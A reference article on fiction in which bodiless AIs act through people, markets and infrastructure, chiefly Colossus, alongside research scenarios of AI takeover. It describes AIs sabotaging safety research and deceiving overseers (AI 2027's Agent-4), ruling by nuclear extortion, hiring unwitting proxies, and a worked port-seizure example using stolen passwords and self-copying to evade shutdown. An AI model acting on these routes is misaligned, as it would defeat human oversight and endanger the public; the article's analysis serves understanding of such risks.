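# Films and series in which AI acts through people, markets and infrastructure

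## What does it mean for an AI to act without a body, and how rare is it on screen?

A stock plot in films and television series about artificial intelligence (AI) is the takeover, in which an AI deliberately seizes control and humans cannot reverse it. The AI is usually a robot or has robots to act for it. Paula Murphy, a scholar of AI in film, traces the plot in *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Her examples run from *The Invisible Boy* (1957), in which a supercomputer rebels, to *Atlas* (2024), in which a renegade android leads an uprising that causes three million human casualties.

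In a much smaller group of stories, the AI has no body, or hardly any, and acts through existing people, bank accounts, phone lines and weapons. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *Person of Interest*, *Transcendence* and the two *Mission: Impossible* films about a program called the Entity belong mainly to this group, though each departs from the pattern in some way.

### The definition

An AI acts without a body when it sends only messages, money or commands, and people or existing machines do the physical work.

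Suppose a program has an email account and the details of a payment card. It emails a hardware shop to order a padlock for delivery to another town. A clerk packs the padlock and a courier delivers it, so the program has moved a physical object without touching it. Neither the clerk nor the courier has any reason to wonder who placed the order, since shops get orders by email all day.

The clerk in this example is a human proxy, a person who carries out an AI's wishes, knowingly or not. The clerk is doing a normal job, but screenwriters have also written proxies who obey because the AI has threatened a relative, because it pays well, or because they believe in its goals.

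Commands work in the same way, except that they go to a machine, such as a door lock, a set of traffic lights or a missile silo. Somebody else built the machine for another purpose, and the AI needs only a connection and the authority (or a stolen password) to operate it. The most valuable targets are infrastructure, the shared systems a society runs on, such as power grids, communications, payments and weapons control.

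An AI without a body still runs on computers that somebody has to house and power, and several of these plots depend on that fact. The practical question is how a program with no hands gets physical things done, such as having a padlock delivered. Critics sometimes have a broader question in mind, about what a person is. An essay in the film journal Senses of Cinema reads AI films as arguments about dualism, the view of Plato and Descartes that the mind is distinct from the body, and finds that recent films increasingly let the mind continue without the body.

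Stories in which an AI commands robots are an awkward case, and it makes more sense to count them separately. VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), might technically meet the definition, because it has no body of its own and the household robots it turns on their owners already existed. But those robots can walk, grab and fight, so in practice they serve as VIKI's body, and the film looks like any other robot uprising.

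### Four works

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a novel by D. F. Jones, begins with the United States giving a computer inside a mountain control of its nuclear missiles. The designers have made the computer impossible to tamper with. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart and asks to talk to it.

*Person of Interest*, created by Jonathan Nolan, ran for five seasons on the American network CBS, from 2011 to 2016. A programmer has built the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts acts of violence for the government. He and a former soldier act on the cases the government ignores. Later, a rival system called Samaritan comes online with fewer ethical constraints.

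In Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* (2014), the wife of a dying AI researcher copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The film leaves open for most of its length whether the copy is still her husband.

Christopher McQuarrie directed *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025). The villain in both films is the Entity, a program that has escaped its makers and can enter almost any network. Governments want to own it, and the agent Ethan Hunt wants to destroy it.

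### Counting screen AIs by form

There is no official register of fictional AIs, but Robert Fisher of the University of Edinburgh has kept a large list of AI films for many years. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Cinema* (Fisher, 2013) explains what the list includes, and he has since extended it to films from 2023. He records what sort of body the AI has in each film, among other details.

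That makes a rough count possible, based on Fisher's own description of the body and counting each entry once. An entry goes under "computer or software only" if he describes a computer, a program or a voice and mentions no robot, vehicle, wearable device or human-looking figure. Films with both a computer and a robot get their own row.

| Form of the AI, as Fisher describes it | Entries | Share |
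|---|---|---|
| Robot, android or other moving machine | 308 | 71% |
| Computer or software only | 49 | 11% |
| Both computer and robot | 32 | 7% |
| Human-looking figure on a screen or in a virtual world | 19 | 4% |
| Part of a suit, vehicle, weapon or implant, or unclear | 27 | 6% |

The total is about 435. Some entries fit two rows, so each figure could shift by a few, but no reasonable sorting would close the six-to-one gap between robots and software.

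Most of the 49 also fall outside this report's subject. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* has no mobile body and kills people, but it controls only one spaceship. The Red Queen of the *Resident Evil* films defends an underground laboratory, and the computer in *Smart House* (1999) runs a family home. These AIs already control the doors and air supply around their victims, so they don't need to persuade, pay or deceive anyone outside. Other entries feature helpers, such as Tony Stark's assistant in *Iron Man*, or a companion, as in *Her*.

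An AI that acts through people, markets and infrastructure has a harder task, because most of what it needs belongs to other people. Only eight of the 49 clearly fit: *Alphaville*, *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), *Eagle Eye*, *Echelon Conspiracy*, *Transcendence* and *Superintelligence*. Three or four more could fit on a looser reading. That is two or three films in every hundred.

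How far should one trust this? The list has several biases, and they pull in different directions.

- Fisher leaves out most television, which removes *Person of Interest* altogether. He also has no entry for the *Mission: Impossible* films. So the list misses two of the four works above, and the true share of such stories is probably somewhat higher.
- He keeps biological androids and cyborgs on separate lists, on the ground that they think more or less as humans do. Adding them would raise the share of AIs with bodies.
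- Walk-on parts count as much as villains. The robot taxi driver in *Total Recall* (1990) has an entry, and so does a vacuum cleaner in a comedy of 1966.
- He usually describes only the most prominent AI. His entry for *Alien* covers the android Ash and leaves out the ship's computer, Mother.

Fisher names *2001*, its sequel *2010*, *Colossus* and *Dark Star* as the most interesting films on the list because their AIs have distinct personalities that develop as they deal with people. None of the four is mainly about a robot, which makes them atypical of the list.

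### Other surveys

A second count does include television. *Gendered AI* (2019), a Sci-fi Interfaces blog series on how screen AIs present as male or female, sorts 327 characters from 1927 to 2018 by type of body. It separates "architectural" AIs, which are stuck to the walls of a building, from "disembodied" ones, which have no particular body or only a makeshift one. It gives HAL as an example of the architectural type and the Machine from *Person of Interest* as an example of the disembodied type.

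A later Sci-fi Interfaces post lists nine disembodied AIs with a male or female voice, eight of them female. Adding the Machine makes at least ten out of 327, or about 3 percent. This agrees with the figure from Fisher's list partly by luck, since the blogger's category is broader about what the AI does. It includes the voice in Spider-Man's suit, the ship in *WALL·E* and the onboard AI of a giant fighting robot in *Pacific Rim*, none of which influences a society from a distance. Only a few of the ten do anything like what the Entity does. The blogger warns that the survey is not exhaustive and favours well-known titles, so obscure examples may be missing.

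Academic studies mostly sort AIs by their role in the story. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, found 113 films about robots and AI on the Internet Movie Database and ran text-analysis software over 565 pages of synopses. They identified four representations, which differ in whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it works for or against humanity. Their "institutional" AI, a system against humanity, comes closest to the subject here, but a system can have an army of robots, and an individual can exist entirely in software, as the researcher in *Transcendence* does. Murphy's *AI in the Movies* (2024) does consider form. Some of the AIs in it are digital, some are robots, some move between the two, and some have no material existence. Her research covered more than 50 films, enough for close reading but too few for a reliable percentage.

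Sci-fi Interfaces offers some guesses about why so many AIs look human. One is cost, since an actor and a line of dialogue are enough to make a robot, without a puppet or special effects. This seems a weak explanation for the shortage of bodiless AIs, because a voice on a loudspeaker is cheaper still. The blog's other guesses explain it better: audiences read feelings most easily in human faces, actors like to use theirs, and people mainly want stories about people. There is also very little to film when an AI acts through bank transfers. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* describes the Entity as underwhelming and asks whether popcorn cinema now faces thirty years of "boring AI villainy".

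### Other works of the kind

These come closest to the definition, though some of them also contain robots or give the AI a face.

- *Alphaville* (1965): Jean-Luc Godard's computer Alpha 60 governs a city and has people killed for showing emotion.
- *WarGames* (1983): a military computer shows American officers a Soviet attack that is not happening, and nearly gets a real war out of it.
- *Ghost in the Shell* (1995): a program known as the Puppet Master hacks people's computerised brains and uses them to commit its crimes.
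- *Eagle Eye* (2008): a Pentagon surveillance computer telephones strangers and forces them, step by step, into an assassination plot.
- *Echelon Conspiracy* (2009): a surveillance system steers its targets with text messages, some of which make them rich.
- *Westworld*, season 3 (2020): a predictive system called Rehoboam quietly decides what course people's lives will take. The androids of the earlier seasons are still around, so this is a mixed case.
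- *Superintelligence* (2020): an AI studies one ordinary woman while it makes up its mind about humanity.
- *Mrs. Davis* (2023): in this series a popular app talks to its users through earpieces and sends them on errands, and a nun sets out to shut it down.
- *Afraid* (2024): a home assistant wins over a family and then manages people well beyond the house.

The newest films have not moved decisively toward AI that acts without a body. Besides *The Final Reckoning*, the nearest recent example is *Mercy* (2026), in which an AI judge tries a detective for murder and can draw on police and public cameras. The example fits only partly, because the state gave the AI its authority and it did not have to gain any itself. Meanwhile, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) set one robot against another, and *Tron: Ares* (2025) gave bodies to characters who began as pure software.

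## How could an AI with no body gain power, according to researchers?

Journalists tend to describe two ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: people could use a powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* drew this distinction in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that rogue AI might destroy humanity. *Colossus*, *Person of Interest*, *Transcendence* and the Entity films are mostly about loss of control. Researchers have argued for nearly twenty years about how a program that can only send messages could gain power over people who could switch it off.

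### Ordering by email

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a much-repeated answer in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagined an AI that has suddenly become far cleverer than any human and has nothing but an internet connection. It proceeds in five steps.

1. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs and write the DNA that codes for them.
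2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and deliver by courier. Some already promised to do this within 72 hours.
3. It finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. This machinery builds better machinery, until the AI has microscopic machines that copy themselves and can build almost anything.

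Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take about a week. The second and third steps repeat the padlock order with a different parcel. The laboratory staff and the courier do their normal jobs, and only the person with the beaker does anything unusual. The last two steps need a technology that nobody has built, and a reader who doubts that it is possible can reasonably reject the scenario at that point.

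The example was what he had been able to think of, not a forecast, and he expected a smarter mind to find something better. The general idea came from computer security, where an intruder combines several small weaknesses to take control of a whole machine. An AI could do the same with weaknesses in the physical world, and if one path was blocked it would try another.

Yudkowsky also advised designers to assume that an AI will have unlimited power. He argued that if an AI would hurt people with such power, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. This is sensible engineering advice, but it isn't evidence that an AI would obtain such power, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky has remained pessimistic about the outcome, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

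Yudkowsky argued that an AI with self-copying machines would not need robot armies, blackmail or slow economic pressure. Screenwriters have mostly used blackmail and omitted the proteins in his scenario. Of the four works, only *Transcendence* has anything like his molecular machinery.

### Getting promoted

*AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), involves no exotic technology until near the end. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of the work of designing their successors. One of these AIs, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it. Its goals are, roughly, to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.

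Agent-4 doesn't try to break out of its data centre, because it has no reason to. As long as it looks obedient, the company keeps giving it more to do, including its own cybersecurity and the design of the next model. It quietly does bad work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

OpenBrain then finds evidence against Agent-4. Another AI notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been spending effort on sabotage. Somebody leaks a memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, because none of the evidence is conclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

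In the darker of the two endings, the US government deploys the company's AI throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI cites the race with China as a reason to use it even more widely, which officials already wanted to do, and its opponents lose credibility. The country then rapidly builds robots under the AI's direction. In 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

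The robots arrive only after the AI has won the political fight. Most of its power comes from people who formally grant it because they want what the AI can do for them, which is much less like a film than the final massacre.

In the other ending, the company slows down and builds an AI that obeys its overseers. A small committee of executives and officials then holds power over everyone else, and happens to use it fairly well.

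The scenario's writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They acknowledge how much they were guessing, and compare writing the later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, expects AI to master hacking before biological weapons. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he counts this order as good news for biosafety, because governments would face hard security questions early and might have some rules in place before the worse danger came. An AI that wanted to stay unnoticed would presumably also see that hacking first could prompt governments to prepare.

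### RAND's attempt to find a way to extinction

In 2025, the scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, tried to disprove their own hypothesis. They had hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out.

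In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes what researchers found when they asked whether an AI could kill everyone. They did not consider whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Nuclear war ranked as the least promising of the three routes. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would send up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

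The team also considered three ways an AI might bring about a launch, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain, the AI could deceive the people in that chain with propaganda or false technical data, or it could take control without permission. *Colossus* depicted the first of these and *WarGames* the second, decades earlier.

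The researchers found engineered disease harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. By then, according to The Sociable's report on the study, the infrastructure the AI ran on would almost certainly have shut down. The researchers could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, but they would not rule it out.

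The third route, deliberately overheating the planet, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. An industry of that size would be difficult to hide from international monitors, and the researchers admitted they could not quite see what an AI would contribute.

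From the three routes they drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it.

Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about because an AI that lacked any one of these four abilities would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He still thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

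The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, thinks RAND started in the wrong place. Its response, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI would take control first and kill people later. Once in control, it could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them make weapons on a pretext, and it could take as long as it liked. This is a fair point about the last stage, but it assumes the AI has already won control, which is the step that most needs explaining.

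It also shows that RAND's result has little bearing on most films, because extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. An AI that wants to rule people has to keep many of them alive, and it can leave the remote islands alone.

### Five conditions

RAND's list can be adapted to stories about power. The first item, the wish to exterminate humanity, can be dropped because it is a motive. The item about persuading people and hiding from them combines two abilities, since an AI could be good at recruiting people but bad at hiding from them. The list also omits money and computing power, although Yudkowsky's AI has to pay a laboratory and the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 need chips to run on.

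With those changes there are five conditions. The list is this reference's own, and RAND has not endorsed it.

1. Access to systems: the AI can operate the machines that matter, whether it stole a password or somebody gave it the job.
2. Money and computing: it can pay for goods, services and the chips it runs on, or take them.
3. Human help: people do what it cannot do itself, knowingly or not.
4. Safety from being stopped: nobody notices in time, or nobody is able to switch it off, or nobody dares.
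5. Running without human upkeep: electricity, cooling, repairs and spare parts continue without people.

The fourth may depend as much on the defenders as on the AI, because officials who cannot agree on what is happening will be slow to shut the AI down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools towards a goal). One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* names deception, self-preservation and self-copying as warning signs, but finds no clear consensus on which abilities would lead to a loss of control.

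Suppose an AI wants to control a container port. It earns money doing translations online under a false name and uses it to rent servers. It buys a stolen password for the program that schedules the cranes. It hires a contractor to install a network box in the control room, and the contractor thinks the port's owner placed the order. It copies itself to servers in several countries, so that closing one data centre won't shut it down. Now it can stop the cranes whenever it likes and demand something in return for restarting them.

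That meets the first four conditions, at least until someone traces the servers or switches the cranes to manual control. It does not meet the fifth, because the cranes need electricians, who can stop working.

An AI that only wants to give orders could depend on people for years, but one that wants to get rid of them would first have to replace their labor. This is why the AI in *AI 2027* has robots built before it uses biological weapons.

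### The slow world outside the computer

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this reasoning starts from a confusion. In the essay's summary, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split the vague idea of intelligence into capability, which is roughly what a system is able to do, and power, which is what it is in a position to do to the world. A program can become much more capable while gaining very little power.

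Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people use a system, so companies, regulators and individuals get many chances to step in. They think this would hold even for an AI that could improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside it, and should be. In the port example, the owner could require a person to turn a physical key before any crane moves. The AI could not turn the key itself, however capable it became, but it might bribe someone to do it.

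The second part of the objection is about time. In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, early adoption of those products, and the slow adaptation of everything around them. He expects each stage to have a speed limit and the effects to be spread over decades.

An AI acting in secret would also have to wait for physical work. Yudkowsky supposed that his AI might think a million times faster than a person. At that speed, a 72-hour wait for the laboratory would allow as much thinking as a person could do in about 8,000 years, but more thinking would not make the delivery arrive sooner. If the first batch of protein failed, the AI would have to wait again. His schedule of about a week works only if almost nothing fails, which is rare in laboratory work.

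Yudkowsky recognized that relying on people would slow down a fast-thinking AI, and argued that it would make getting fast machinery a priority. Once it had that machinery, events would move at the AI's pace. Until then, it would depend on couriers and strangers, and its progress would be slow.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep a dangerous AI under control without getting its goals right. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a concrete reason to doubt the first claim, namely that a government that fears losing a race will not wait decades to use its best system.

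*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, covers much of the same ground with another year of evidence. Its author suspects that people like the normal-technology view because they want it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. The suspicion may well be right, but wanting the view to be true does not make it false.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises a different doubt, pointing out that only one side in the scenario has AI superpowers. It argues that killing everyone with disease would be far from a "slam-dunk" if the defenders had strong AI too. This bears on the fourth condition, because an AI that could easily outwit an unaided security team might not outwit one with an equally good AI of its own. This depends on the defenders' AI being on their side, but in *AI 2027* the company had put Agent-4 in charge of its security.

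The slow-world objection seems strong against a takeover in a week but much weaker against one that takes years. Agent-4 doesn't need to hurry, and people give it the access that the port AI had to steal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to use their chances to say no, while *AI 2027* describes a committee that has such a chance and falls a couple of votes short of using it.

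### Why a detailed scenario feels likelier than it is

All these scenarios are persuasive partly because they are specific, which is a reason for caution. "An AI takes control of a port by hiring a contractor who thinks the owner sent him" sounds more plausible than "An AI takes control of a port", but it cannot be more likely, because it is only one of the ways an AI could take control of a port. Thinking that the more specific claim is more likely is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

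Suppose an AI must meet all five conditions, and that it has a 70 percent chance of meeting each one once it has met those before it. The figure is made up, but it sounds generous. The chance of meeting the first two is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. It falls to 34 percent for three, 24 percent for four, and about 17 percent for all five. Someone who finds each step likely may therefore believe the whole plan would work, even though it would fail about five times out of six.

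The overall chance of success depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step. An AI skilled enough to get through the first two steps would probably be good at the rest. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 77 percent.

Another reply, already contained in Yudkowsky's remark about blocked paths, is that many different routes can lead to the same end. *AI 2027* makes much the same point about its own scenario, which was one of many branches explored. It presents that one in full because a vague claim would have been hard to argue with. Showing that one story is improbable does not show that its ending is improbable too. If four independent routes each had a 17 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 53 percent.

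Real routes share steps, though, so their chances of success are linked. Suppose every route depends on the AI not being switched off early, and the chance of that is the same 70 percent. The chance that at least one of four routes succeeds is then about 47 percent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 70 percent. A reliable way of switching an AI off would therefore do more good than guarding any single route, because it would make all of them less likely to succeed.

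## How does Colossus rule the world by threat alone?

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a government deliberately builds a computer without an off switch, though a reliable one may be the best general defence against a dangerous AI. Colossus controls nuclear missiles, and officials believe it will fire them, so it can rule without commanding robots or earning money. For most of the film, it doesn't need to lie either.

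### Handing over the missiles

Frame Rated's *Colossus* describes the opening, in which the computer's chief designer, Charles Forbin, walks through its vast halls, switches it on and closes a bomb-proof hatch behind him. After that, nobody can get in. Colossus sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a lethal belt of radiation around it. The President tells the press that this is a safety feature because neither missiles nor people can reach the machine.

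Colossus also monitors electronic signals worldwide through more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them, which becomes important later. Colossus receives its nuclear arsenal at a public ceremony, whereas the Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films has to break into nuclear arsenals.

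Almost at once, Colossus reports "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The other system is Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same job, and the CIA had seen only hints of it. Colossus asks for a line to Guardian. The President agrees, hoping to find out what the Soviet machine can do, and Moscow agrees too. The computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in under an hour and then develop a shared language that no scientist on either side can read. The two leaders can no longer tell whether military secrets are passing down the line, so they cut it.

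Both computers demand that the line between them be restored. Colossus's display reads "ACTION WILL BE TAKEN", and then "MISSILE LAUNCHED". Colossus has fired a missile at a Siberian oil field, and Guardian has fired one at an air base in Texas. The leaders give in, and Colossus shoots down the missile bound for Texas. The Soviets do not reconnect Guardian in time, and Colossus's missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town.

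Both governments then lie to hide Colossus's first attack on them, though Colossus has not asked them to. Washington announces that a missile veered off course in a test and destroyed itself, Moscow blames a large meteorite, and the public carries on as normal.

### Why officials obey

From then on, people do most of the killing for Colossus. Forbin flies to Rome for a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Kuprin. The computers find out, decide that one designer is enough and threaten to hit Moscow with a missile unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin. The agents shoot him in front of Forbin. Later, some programmers try and fail to overload Colossus. Guards execute them outside Forbin's window and, on the computer's orders, leave the bodies there for 24 hours, according to the blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024).

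These guards are human proxies who know they are serving Colossus. Colossus has no police force of its own, so it uses the existing ones. It threatens a city, the leaders pass its orders down, and guards and agents carry them out as they normally would.

Colossus's rule depends on people believing its threat. A human leader who threatens to destroy a city may back out, out of conscience or fear of retaliation. Colossus has no reason to fear retaliation, because the mountain protects it and its partner controls the only other large arsenal. The cold-war strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat becomes more credible when the person making it limits his own future choices. Forbin's team did that for Colossus by making it impossible to interfere with.

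Real people may react to automated threats in a similar way. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who study international security, gave more than 100 serving British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. The decision to strike was either controlled by people or left to an automated system that would respond when it detected NATO forces intervening. According to Fakti's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their article, the automated system made the public over 13 percent more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. The researchers call the effect moderate, since many people did not change their minds. Answering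 a survey is also much easier than deciding in a real crisis.

Colossus does not expect to rely on fear forever. Late in the film it calls itself World Control and addresses the whole planet. "Obey me and live or disobey me and die", it says, as quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. But it also promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest. Such rule would be more stable, and closer to the willing handover of power in *AI 2027*.

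### What Colossus still needs

Colossus begins with most of the five conditions met. The government has given it access to the missiles and paid for its computing. It needs no money of its own, because it can order a government to spend. When it wants a larger computer complex on Crete, it orders the island's 500,000 inhabitants to leave. The mountain that houses it and the threat of retaliation keep people from stopping it.

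Colossus never manages to run without human upkeep, though, so it has to extort help. Its missiles need maintenance crews, and the computer itself needs programmers. After having the saboteurs shot, it names their replacements, which shows that it still depends on having some programmers alive.

Colossus depends on human workers, so in principle people could resist by all refusing to work at once. Colossus could then punish them only by destroying the people it needs. But the first crew to refuse would be the first to die, so every crew would rather wait for another to start. Colossus can make an example of one town at a time, so a strike would have to begin nearly everywhere on the same day, and the organisers would have to arrange it on telephone lines that Colossus monitors.

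### Secret disarmament

Forbin proposes disabling the missiles instead, because maintenance crews can reach them and nobody can reach the computer. Without working missiles, Colossus could not punish anyone for ignoring its orders. The American and Soviet governments draw up a three-year plan to replace the detonation triggers with undetectable fakes. Unlike an open attack, this would not alert Colossus, which would believe it was still armed until a warhead failed to detonate.

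Colossus then appears to make the job easier. Because it can't aim the missiles itself, it orders both countries to point them at nations it does not yet control. Crews now have an excuse to work on missiles everywhere, and the conspirators expect to finish much sooner than planned.

The plan is weak because nearly every swap has to go unnoticed. Suppose there are 1,000 missiles and each swap has a 99.9 percent chance of going unnoticed. The chance of completing all 1,000 undetected is only about 37 percent. Getting halfway wouldn't help much either, because Colossus could still rule with 500 working missiles.

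Forbin does find a way to talk privately. He claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and bargains with Colossus for four private nights a week. Colossus keeps its word and switches off the bedroom camera. But the crews have to do the work in the silos, where Colossus has already ordered people to install cameras and microphones. They obeyed, as they had obeyed its other orders, and so helped to defeat their own best plan.

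Colossus lets the conspirators think they are succeeding. Then, during its worldwide broadcast, it detonates two missiles in their silos, one in each country, killing thousands of people. Waiting for the broadcast is cruel but sensible, because a public punishment frightens far more people than a secret one.

### What the novel does differently

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) has much the same plot, set in the 1990s. In the novel, Forbin doubts from the start whether a machine should have absolute military power, but a President eager to be rid of the burden overrides him. The film's characters show hardly any such doubt. A commentary also titled *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California website, calls this strange. The novel is more believable because governments often go ahead with risky projects despite warnings.

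The punishments also differ in the novel. The computers destroy both of their first missiles once the leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. When Colossus discovers the disarmament plan, it sets off a tampered warhead and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. The new computer complex is to be built on the Isle of Wight instead of Crete.

At the end of the film, Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" He gives the same reply in the novel, but the book ends with "Never?"

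### Real nuclear command

The nearest real equivalent to Colossus was the Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand. Fakti's *Армагедон на автопилот*, which carries a longer version of Schwartz and Horowitz's article, explains that Perimeter watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not contact the top leadership, it could automatically pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking operator. A person still made the final decision, and the system existed to strike back after an attack, whereas Colossus gives orders in peacetime. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand.

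Official policy has moved the other way. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers this an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. They think nuclear AI is currently a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

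A promise about the final decision doesn't cover the steps before it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials call the agreement only a starting point and discuss how AI could enter early-warning and decision-support systems. The main concern in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is AI that predicts an enemy launch or helps to disable the weapons beforehand. A president who has sole authority to launch but sees only what the software shows has less control than the agreement suggests, a danger closer to the one in *WarGames* than to the one in *Colossus*.

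There have been few firm commitments since 2024. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks* lists the declaration's four points, and human control over AI is not among them. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders set no deadline or format for the talks.

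They may still have discussed the subject. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control around the summit. It also claims that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 United Nations resolution calling for exclusive human control. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and both claims need better confirmation.

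### Language models in nuclear wargames

Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated nuclear crises because nobody has observed an AI in charge of real nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

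The figures below give the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, after it had chosen a less extreme but still very aggressive action. Gemini's 7 percent is a single game, the only one in which a model deliberately chose all-out war.

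Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* wrongly states in its opening that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. That figure, from the first column of the table, is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which does not involve using the weapons.

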